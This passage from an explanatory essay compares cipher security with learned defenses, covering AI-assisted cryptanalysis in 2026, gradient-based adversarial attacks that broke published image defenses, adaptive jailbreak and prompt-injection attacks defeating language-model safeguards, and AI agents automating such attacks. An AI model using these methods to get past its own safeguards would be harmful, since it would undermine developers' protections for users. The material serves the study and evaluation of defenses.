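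Researchers have since used the refutation to attack structured lattices on ordinary computers. CIRG describes these attacks as slightly subexponential and separate from Anthropic's quantum algorithm. If the attacks use OpenAI's algorithm directly, they should be impractical against real keys because its threshold is enormous. Cryptographers should be more worried that experts had believed the hypothesis for 27 years, since public-key schemes depend on beliefs of the same kind.

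### Old RSA keys and an undisclosed weakness

Older public-key cryptography also weakened in 2026. In September an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. This was the second factoring record in 16 days, but ordinary computers still cannot break 2,048-bit keys (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

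In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found ways to forge 1,024-bit RSA signatures and factor 1,024-bit keys with less computation (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). NIST stopped approving keys of this size for new signatures after 2013. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the computation fell by a factor of 3.5 and that one forgery takes four billion requests. Kovacs reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. But TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* describes a way to forge signatures without factoring the key, which is practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses.

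The most serious news of the year came on December 2, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but gave few details. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes the notice as calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office jointly said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

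Both statements could be true if the attacks are real but still require a lot of computation, or if they affect only some systems, but neither statement explains this. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. They said the weaknesses were in "the underlying mathematics", so they aren't programming errors that a software update could fix. They also said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

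Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). He too saw no immediate threat. The recommended move to post-quantum standards suggests that the weaknesses are in the older public-key schemes those standards replace. The Rupture Brief points out that the companies didn't say whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, which Bitcoin's signatures use.

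### Will AI shorten the warning time?

Matthew Green became more pessimistic about AI cryptanalysis during 2026. In a July post excerpted by Willison (2026), he wrote that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, unless it undermined all the hard problems at once. Many new standards were still under consideration, so people could discard the weak ones and gain confidence in the rest. He also expected symmetric ciphers to hold up because they are deliberately messy, and he doubted that more intelligence would help break them. By October he warned that AI might vastly outperform people at attacking both symmetric and public-key ciphers.

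Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, disagrees, because cryptographers build in more protection than they think they need. He also distinguishes results that astonish the field from results that let someone read real messages. He imagines an extreme version of AES, with 512-bit blocks and keys and 128 rounds, and can't conceive of anyone breaking it. But extra rounds don't stop every kind of attack, as the related-key attack on AES-256 showed.

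Aumasson gives more technical reasons for trusting symmetric ciphers. Designers have proofs for the ways of using them, such as counter mode, so an attacker must usually attack the cipher itself. The hash function BLAKE3, for example, alternates XOR with ordinary addition, and each operation destroys the regularity that would make the other easy to analyze. Much of cryptanalysis is also experimental. Cryptanalysts look for small statistical biases without always knowing why they exist, so skill at proving theorems helps less. The evidence so far supports him on this point, since the best AI attack on AES reaches only seven of ten rounds.

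In July, though, Aumasson went further and predicted that language models wouldn't break any established cryptographic scheme. The December disclosures make that prediction harder to defend, although the companies announced "weaknesses" and haven't shown that anyone can exploit them in practice. Pimpale argued in September that public-key encryption depends on shaky assumptions, and events since then have strengthened his argument.

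Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, gives a reason to think factoring is safer than other mathematical problems. He suggests that language models make discoveries by connecting specialties that few people combine. But factoring is so famous and easy to explain that an expert in almost any field would already have noticed a connection to it. This may partly explain why 2,048-bit RSA has outlasted newer schemes, but it gives little reason to think less familiar problems are safe.

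Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomes the new attacks. She argues that confidence in cryptography should come from surviving attacks and adapting to new ones (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She wants designers to choose key sizes that allow for AI's progress, and researchers to report dangerous findings responsibly. Slowing the research, she argues, wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

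The warning time has two periods, and AI may affect them differently. The first runs from a scheme's adoption to the first serious attack, and AI is probably shortening it for public-key schemes, given the lattice algorithm and the December disclosures. The second runs from that attack to a practical break. For DES and SHA-1, its length depended partly on the price of computers, which AI mathematicians can't change much. They could still find better versions of an attack quickly, and in a case like SIKE the second period hardly exists.

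If a weakness is kept secret, the time available to replace the cryptography can also run out before the public learns of the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government and then the public, but someone else who found a weakness could start reading messages instead.

### Replacing an algorithm in a running system

Most internet software can change algorithms without a redesign, an ability engineers call cryptographic agility. In TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, the browser sends a list of the methods it supports and the server picks one. This agility let ML-KEM spread quickly, and Martin reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large network company, now uses ML-KEM.

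The same flexibility can let an attacker bring old algorithms back, so a replacement is complete only when people switch the old algorithm off. In 2015 researchers published the Logjam attack, in which an attacker between a browser and a server could trick both into using 512-bit Diffie-Hellman keys. US export rules had required such weak keys in the 1990s, and many servers still accepted them.

During a transition, a hybrid avoids relying on a single algorithm. The two computers agree on one secret using ML-KEM and another using an older method, usually an elliptic curve. They then hash the two secrets together to get the key for AES. An attacker who recovers only one secret still can't calculate the key. ML-KEM's middle version adds only a little over two kilobytes to each new connection.

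Hybrids have already proved useful. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web connections, always together with an elliptic curve. When SIKE was broken three years later, anyone who had recorded those connections still had to break the elliptic curve. In the current combination, ML-KEM still protects the connection if the December weaknesses turn out to affect elliptic curves, and the elliptic curve may still protect it if someone finds a practical attack on ML-KEM for ordinary computers. A large quantum computer would break the elliptic curve, leaving only ML-KEM. CIRG therefore wants NIST to standardize more public-key schemes with different mathematical foundations, even if they are less efficient.

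Schneier thinks people could still manage with symmetric cryptography if all public-key encryption failed. Kerberos, a login system from the 1980s, worked this way, with a central server that shared a secret key with each user. To avoid trusting a single server, two people could get one piece of their key from each of five servers. This would be less convenient and make some protections much more complicated, but strangers could still communicate securely.

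Some deployed cryptography is much harder to replace. A device may have its signature-checking method built permanently into a chip, and Bitcoin's users would have to agree on a new kind of signature and move their coins to it. Replacing an algorithm also doesn't protect messages encrypted with the old one that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the ability to change algorithms is a better measure of readiness than faith in any one of them. AES and ML-KEM are static defenses, but the systems that use them can be designed to switch algorithms. Because the new algorithm does the same job as the old one, engineers can keep most of the surrounding system. They can make the change years before an attack becomes practical.

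## What adaptive attacks did to learned defenses

Users have seldom had years of warning before a learned defense failed. Researchers broke defensive distillation the year after it was proposed, and over the next decade they defeated many other learned defenses. For image classifiers, they mostly used variations on one simple attack.

### Following the gradient

The attack on the panda picture took a single step. But the gradient describes the loss only near the image where the attacker calculated it, so one big step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* gives the general rule. With a limit on the change to each pixel, it becomes

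$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $y$ is the correct label and $\alpha$ is the step size. $B$ is the set of images in which every pixel is within $\epsilon$ of its original value, and $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ moves any pixel outside that range to the nearest permitted value. The attack starts from a random image in $B$.

Many tests let an attack change each pixel by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel that starts at 100 can take any value from 92 to 108. If the attack has moved it to 107 and the next step adds 2, the projection lowers the result from 109 to 108.

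The tester repeats this for every test image and counts how many the model still labels correctly, which gives its robust accuracy. This number is an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. Testers often improve an attack by choosing a different loss, one that is high when the particular defense fails.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers. The first didn't know there was a detector, and the second had a full copy of it. The third knew how the designers had trained the detector but had no copy, so the third attacker trained a substitute and relied on the same images fooling both.

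Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack. Against an attacker with a full copy of the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh category, "adversarial", to a digit classifier and trained it on attacked images. It caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of the extra category. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack against the eleven-category classifier, trying to make it output a particular wrong digit. They succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only about 10% larger than for an unprotected network.

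Gong and colleagues had trained a separate detector, so an attack had to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner merged the two into one function. It keeps the classifier's scores $Z_j(x)$ for the ten digits and gives an eleventh category the score

$$(D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_j Z_j(x),$$

where $D(x)$ is the detector's score, which is positive for images it would reject. If the leading digit scores 10 and $D(x)$ is 0.5, the eleventh category scores 15 and wins. If $D(x)$ is −0.5, it scores 5 and the digit wins. A standard attack can treat this function as an ordinary classifier, and it again succeeded every time. The choice of function mattered. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

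### Hidden gradients

PGD fails to find images that fool the model if the gradient is zero, random or wrong, even though those images still exist. Defensive distillation had this problem, which turned out to be common.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, leaving out those that came with proofs. Seven of the nine relied on hiding gradients, and between them they used three methods to do it.

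Some defenses contain a step with no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of bits, so on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing 0.66 to 0.67 leaves the bits the same, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defense forwards, but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. Other defenses clean the image first, for instance with JPEG compression. If $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ the classifier, then $g(x)$ is close to $x$, so the attacker can leave $g$ out of the derivative and use the gradient of $f$ at $g(x)$. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step of the attack, but good enough over many steps.

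Randomness also hides gradients. One defense randomly resized each image and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Its designers called an attack on a larger set of combinations "computationally impossible". But the attacker needs only the average gradient and can estimate it from a random sample of combinations. For another randomized defense, ten samples at each step of the attack were enough.

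The remaining cause is a very long calculation, as in PixelDefend, which uses a generative model (a network trained to produce realistic images) to rebuild each picture bit by bit before classifying it. The gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes when an attacker traces it back through all those steps. Athalye and colleagues avoided this with the same kind of approximation they had used for JPEG compression.

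| Defense | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Best of five image transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |

Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defenses completely. The seventh, Defense-GAN, still classified 55% of handwritten digits correctly. The two defenses that didn't hide their gradients both used adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against it, and their claims held up. Adversarial training alone gave about 50% accuracy at the limit used for thermometer encoding, so adding the encoding had made the model easier to attack.

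A hidden gradient leaves signs that designers can check for. An attack that fails even with no limit on the changes must be faulty, because the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. Taking many steps should work at least as well as taking one, and an attacker with a full copy of the model should do at least as well as one without. The thermometer designers' own results broke this last rule. Images made to fool a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while their direct attack cut it only to 80%.

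### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

Almost no defense papers in 2017 included an adaptive attack, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and colleagues therefore examined whether the newer defenses were robust. They picked thirteen from ICLR and two other leading conferences, aiming for a variety of ideas. They reported on every defense they picked, so they hadn't selected the failures afterwards.

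All thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked fell well short of their claimed accuracy, and most did no better than a model without the defense. The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Twelve of the design teams accepted the results, and the other didn't reply.

Many of the designers had reused an attack that beat some earlier defense without considering what breaking their own defense would require. Others had maximized the wrong loss. Suppose an attack must fool both a classifier and a detector, and the tester adds up a score for each. An image that scores 9 against the classifier and 0 against the detector then ranks above one that scores 4 against both, even if only the second image would fool both. A longer search doesn't help, because it still maximizes the sum.

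One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to hide its gradient, two years after Athalye and colleagues explained why this doesn't work. It keeps only the largest numbers in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input make the output change abruptly. For losses that are hard to differentiate, Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacks that use only the model's outputs, not its gradient.

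### Language-model safeguards

Language models brought two new problems. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads, and the model follows them instead of the user's.

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defenses against adaptive attacks in 2025. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The detector PIGuard did better than most, but 71% of attacks still succeeded.

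The newest comparable results are similar. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong et al., November 2026) tested defenses for AI agents that use websites on a person's behalf, with 10 defense setups for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also get a list of the page's buttons and fields. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time in both groups.

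Weaker attackers succeed less often. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defenses on five models against an attacker who doesn't know which defense is in place and can make only a few attempts. On one of the models, PIGuard blocked every attack in the usual fixed test but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. Some defenses that restrict what an agent may do, instead of judging what it reads, held up. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defenses on one small model. On average, the most successful fixed attack on each defense worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time.

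The two results for PIGuard, 71% and 28%, came from different attackers and different models, so they don't contradict each other. But they show that a success rate is little help in judging a defense unless the tester also states what the attacker knew and how hard they tried.

### Why the original tests misled

An attack can fail because the defense is strong or because the attack is weak. Designers usually tested against fixed attacks and, when these failed, concluded that the defense was strong. A cryptographer would have less excuse for that inference, since the distinguishing game covers every feasible attacker. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does.

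The designers of one randomized defense tested it against an attack that took only one step along one random gradient. PixelDefend's designers dismissed an attack on the whole system as too difficult and computationally intensive. Reporting accuracy separately for each attack can also make a defense look stronger than it is. If one attack fools the model on half the images and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack but zero against an attacker who tries both.

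Careful designers can also miss things. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) gives an example from model inversion, a neighboring field in which attackers try to reconstruct a model's training images.

Struppek and colleagues tested their defense against several modified attacks, including one with larger steps and one with a different loss, but never tried those two changes together. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* reports that the combination does much more damage.

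Standardizing the test helped only partly. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts that after the hidden-gradient failures, researchers adopted AutoAttack, a fixed set of varied attacks that needs no tuning. But *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overstated the robustness of defenses that clean images with diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators. Hidden gradients are again the main reason. Calculating exact gradients for these defenses also takes a lot of memory, which *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) tries to reduce.

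Many researchers then repeated the old mistake with language models by testing new safeguards on fixed sets of prompts that had worked against earlier models. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the testing of image classifiers a decade earlier.

Attackers also have less to gain than in cryptography. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that machine-learning academics don't usually regard breaking a single defense as a research contribution, so attackers tend to publish papers that break eight or ten at once. A designer could therefore publish a defense, and others could build on it, before any outsider had a strong reason to attack it. Carlini and colleagues counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

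### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can design these attacks. To build it, Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers for image defenses with public code. Most of the code they tried wouldn't run after a few hours of effort, but they ended up with 51 working implementations. They added 24 clean, simple implementations of similar defenses from an online course.

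An agent gets the defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return versions of the images altered within the permitted limit. The defense counts as broken if its accuracy on them falls below half its accuracy without an attack. A program can check this by counting the correct labels, so nobody has to judge whether the agent's method was clever.

In the first version, from March 2025, general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. An agent built for the task did better by working in four stages, and the best model for the 51 research defenses got this far:

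| Stage | Defenses completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense correctly on an image | 31 |
| Get a gradient from it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

Many of the agents' attacks failed because of old software. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Other attacks failed because the defenses hid their gradients. In some cases the agent had a gradient that didn't lead to an adversarial example, and it never found the right fix. Giving an agent the published attack on a defense didn't help much, which suggests that agents struggled more with carrying out an attack than with thinking of one.

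The final version, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented that July, reports more successful attacks. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defenses on its own, and a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the course exercises. The gap suggests that many of the research defenses held up because their code was messy, which a designer can't count on for long.

These figures are for models from 2025, so they probably understate what agents can do now. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found new attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES, which are much harder targets. Agents have also started to improve general attack tools. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent wrote algorithms for attacking language models that outperformed the best existing ones. In the March 2025 tests, an attempt to break one image defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so designers can now afford to have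 an agent attack their work before they publish it. If the agent fails, they still won't know whether the defense is strong, because the agent may just be too weak to break it.

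## Learned defenses that kept their claims

The claims made for two learned defenses, adversarial training and randomized smoothing, have held up against the researchers who broke the others, partly because those claims were modest. Adversarial training trains a network on attacked images, and both of the ICLR defenses whose claims survived Athalye and colleagues' tests used it. Randomized smoothing adds noise to the input and comes with a proof of robustness.

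### Training against the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by defining what a robust model should achieve. Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss. They replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause by changing that image within the permitted limits:

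$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, $S$ is the set of permitted changes, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ with labels $y$. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the designer solves the outer minimization. If the designer could bring this average close to zero, almost no permitted change would fool the model, whatever method the attacker used to search.

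Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program estimates it:

1. Take a batch of training images and attack each one with PGD, using the network's current parameters. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps and let each pixel change by up to 8 out of 255.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the attacked images, and adjust the parameters to reduce that loss.
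3. Attack the next batch, using the adjusted network, and repeat.

Danskin's theorem supports step 2. It implies that the gradient at the worst permitted image gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and that the attack finds the worst image. Neither is quite true here, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

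If the attack in step 1 is weak, the network learns to resist only that attack. This happened when Mądry and colleagues trained networks against the one-step attack behind the panda picture. The networks withstood that attack but had no resistance to PGD. To check whether PGD was also missing much stronger attacks, they restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers.

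Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better than projected gradient descent (PGD). They compared this with cryptography, where designers assume that the attacker can do only a feasible amount of computation. The comparison is loose because they limited the attacker's search method rather than the amount of computation.

### One network and its attackers

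Mądry and colleagues ran their main test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel color images in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. Their trained network correctly labeled 87.3% of unaltered test images, and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD had altered them. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images. They described the robustness as significant but "still far from satisfactory".

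They also asked other people to attack it in *cifar10 challenge* (2017). They first kept a network's parameters secret, then released them that December and ranked the submitted attacks. This network did slightly better against PGD than the one in the paper.

| Date | Strongest attack listed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
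| 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |
| April 2026 | No better attack listed | 44.04% |

The network lost three percentage points in more than eight years. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks and counts the model as wrong on an input if any of them succeeds. Of the 49 models in the paper's main tests, 13 lost more than 10 points from their reported accuracy and eight lost more than 30, including one that fell from 66.9% to 26.9%.

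The results also fit the conjecture about gradients. Square Attack, one of the four attacks, uses random search instead of gradients. By itself it left Mądry and colleagues' network with 53.1% accuracy, so it was weaker than PGD. Athalye and colleagues, who had defeated most of the other defenses from the same conference, wrote that they "were not able to break" Mądry and colleagues' defense "at all".

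But from the day the designers released the network, an attacker could fool it on more than half of the images. In the 2019 talk *Attacking Machine Learning*, Carlini called adversarial training "The Last Hope" and then listed its drawbacks. It needed small images, helped only against tiny changes, made training 10 to 50 times slower, and even then worked only half the time.

### What more data and compute buy

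RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack and replaces a model's result if someone finds a stronger attack. In April 2026 its best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and labeled 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues' network ranked 79th of 99 entries, and an undefended network ranked last, with a robust accuracy of 0%.

The runner-up shows why the leaderboard's scores need continual correction. It is the leading model with an added processing step called MeanSparse, which seemed to raise robust accuracy to 75.28%. An attack that accounted for this step lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the accuracy of the leading model alone.

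Robust accuracy is lower on harder tasks. The best score on RobustBench with 100 categories instead of ten is 42.66%. ImageNet is a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 categories. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% on it for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images, though each pixel in ImageNet tests can usually change by only 4 instead of 8.

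Robust models are also still less accurate on ordinary inputs than undefended ones. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard understates this gap. It shows a difference of about one point because its undefended network is old and scores 94.78%, while the best ordinary classifiers get nearly everything right. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with proper undefended counterparts and found that the gap has narrowed but remains substantial, especially with 100 categories.

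The leading CIFAR-10 model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether CIFAR-10 was unsolved simply because nobody had used enough data and compute. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results. With perfect synthetic images it reduces to

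$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. Larger networks and more images shrink the first two terms but leave $E$ unchanged.

The formula helped them allocate compute better. They beat the previous record by about a point with the same training budget and a network less than a third of the size, then set the current record with a larger budget. The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top graphics processors. That is hundreds of millions of times the compute used for the record model.

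To find out why accuracy was predicted to stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong. Three members of the team labeled these images and got about 64% right. If people got all the other images right, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

In many of the images that people got wrong, the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or produced a convincing picture of something else. The team classed 727 images as invalid for such reasons. Excluding them raises the model's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Three colleagues are a small sample, but the result shows a problem with the test. The limit of 8 per pixel is supposed to allow only changes a person would ignore, but it allows more than that for about 7% of the test set.

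Newer studies of scale are harder to interpret. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that each tenfold increase in parameters cut the average attack success rate by about 13 points. But its "attacks", such as random noise, masks and pasted-in objects, were not designed against any particular model.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) provides more direct evidence from language models trained to recognize spam. It measures how much compute adversarial training needs to push the success rate of GCG, a strong gradient-based attack, below 10%. The compute needed grew as roughly $N^{0.6}$, so doubling the model's size multiplied it by about 1.5, while pretraining compute doubled. For the largest model, the defense took only 0.03% of the pretraining compute. But the adversarial training also used GCG, in shorter runs, so the models were tested on a kind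 of attack they had trained against. When the training used a weaker attack that picks words at random, no model of any size reached the target.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that letting a trained model use more compute for each answer also makes it more robust, provided its training enables it to follow security instructions on unfamiliar attacked inputs.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls adversarial training "a standard but flawed defense" for the largest AI systems. Attackers can still consistently get past the safeguards, although developers have made this much harder.

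### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training leaves open the possibility that a better attack exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, rule it out for some images with a proof. Their method turns any classifier $f$ into a new one:

1. Make many copies of the input $x$ and add random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
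2. Run $f$ on all the copies.
3. Return the label that $f$ gives most often.

Suppose $f$ labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies "panda", and $p$ is more than half. An attacker then changes the picture by $\delta$. The length of the change, $\|\delta\|$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. The cloud of noisy copies moves with the picture, but if the change is small, the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. This limits how much the share labeled "panda" can fall.

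To find out how far, Cohen and colleagues worked out which $f$ would be worst for the defender. That $f$ has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack, with everything before it labeled "panda" and everything beyond it labeled something else, so the attack takes the shortest path from $x$ to the boundary.

For "panda" to get a share $p$ of the original vote, the boundary must lie $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from $x$. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve at which a share $p$ of the curve lies below. "Panda" keeps its majority until the center of the cloud reaches the boundary, so no change shorter than

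$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. This distance is the certified radius. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so $R$ is about 0.64. A change of length 0.4 would leave "panda" with at least 68% of the vote.

The proof requires no assumptions about $f$, so it applies to a network of any size. In 2019, the other ways of certifying a network, such as tracking every possible input through it layer by layer, didn't scale to ImageNet.

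In practice the program has to estimate $p$ from a sample. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies come out as "panda", then $p$ is at least 0.89 with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius to about 0.61. Even if all 10,000 copies come out as "panda", the certified radius is only 1.6. Doubling that radius with the same noise would take about 90 billion copies, whereas AES's designers could add far more safety with a few extra rounds.

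Adding more noise is an easier way to get a larger radius, but it hides more of the picture from $f$. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show the resulting loss of accuracy. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

| Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise ($\sigma$) |
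|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71% by removing the noise with a diffusion model and then running an ordinary high-accuracy classifier. PixelDefend also cleaned images with a generative model, and attacks broke it. The 2022 paper's proof treats the diffusion model and the classifier together as $f$, so the guarantee holds however their gradients behave.

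*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports even higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with certification nearly ten times faster. It achieves this by replacing the network with a linear approximation near each image. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires a lower bound on the real network's vote, so these newer certificates are only as reliable as the approximation.

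### How a certificate compares with a cipher

A certificate, like the one-time pad but unlike AES, holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Apart from the small chance that an unlucky sample produced a false certificate, no change within the radius alters the label, so no new algorithm or AI model can find one.

The radius is small, however. On ImageNet, a change of length 0.5 could move one pixel value by half its range, or about 250 values by 8 brightness steps each. Spread evenly over the whole picture, it would move each value by a third of a step. The change that made a network label the panda a gibbon has a length of about 2.7. At radius 3.0, which would cover that change, Cohen and colleagues could certify only 12% of images.

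Certificates also exist for the limit of 8 per pixel that most CIFAR-10 attacks use. One network on RobustBench has a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% against AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. For Mądry and colleagues' network, the true figure is known only to be at most 44.04%. The certified network's precision comes with a large loss of accuracy on unaltered images, of which it classifies only 44.73% correctly.

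A cipher has to protect every message its users send, but even a classifier with 71% certified accuracy has no certificate for the correct label on 29% of test images, and an attacker who can choose the picture will choose one of those. The certificate also guarantees only that the label won't change within the certified radius, so a wrong label can be certified too. Rotating the photograph, or putting a large sticker over part of the panda, usually changes the image by far more than that radius. *Position* (2025) argues in its subtitle that certified robustness does not (yet) imply model security.

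## Why a trained model has no hardness assumption beneath it

A certificate protects only a small neighborhood around each input. To cover everything an attacker might send, a classifier would need something like the assumption behind AES, that nobody can break it with a feasible amount of computation. That assumption is false for ordinary trained models, since attackers keep finding inputs that fool them. AES has no security proof by reduction to a simpler problem either, so the lack of one can't explain the difference. At least five other factors might.

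### What counts as a mistake

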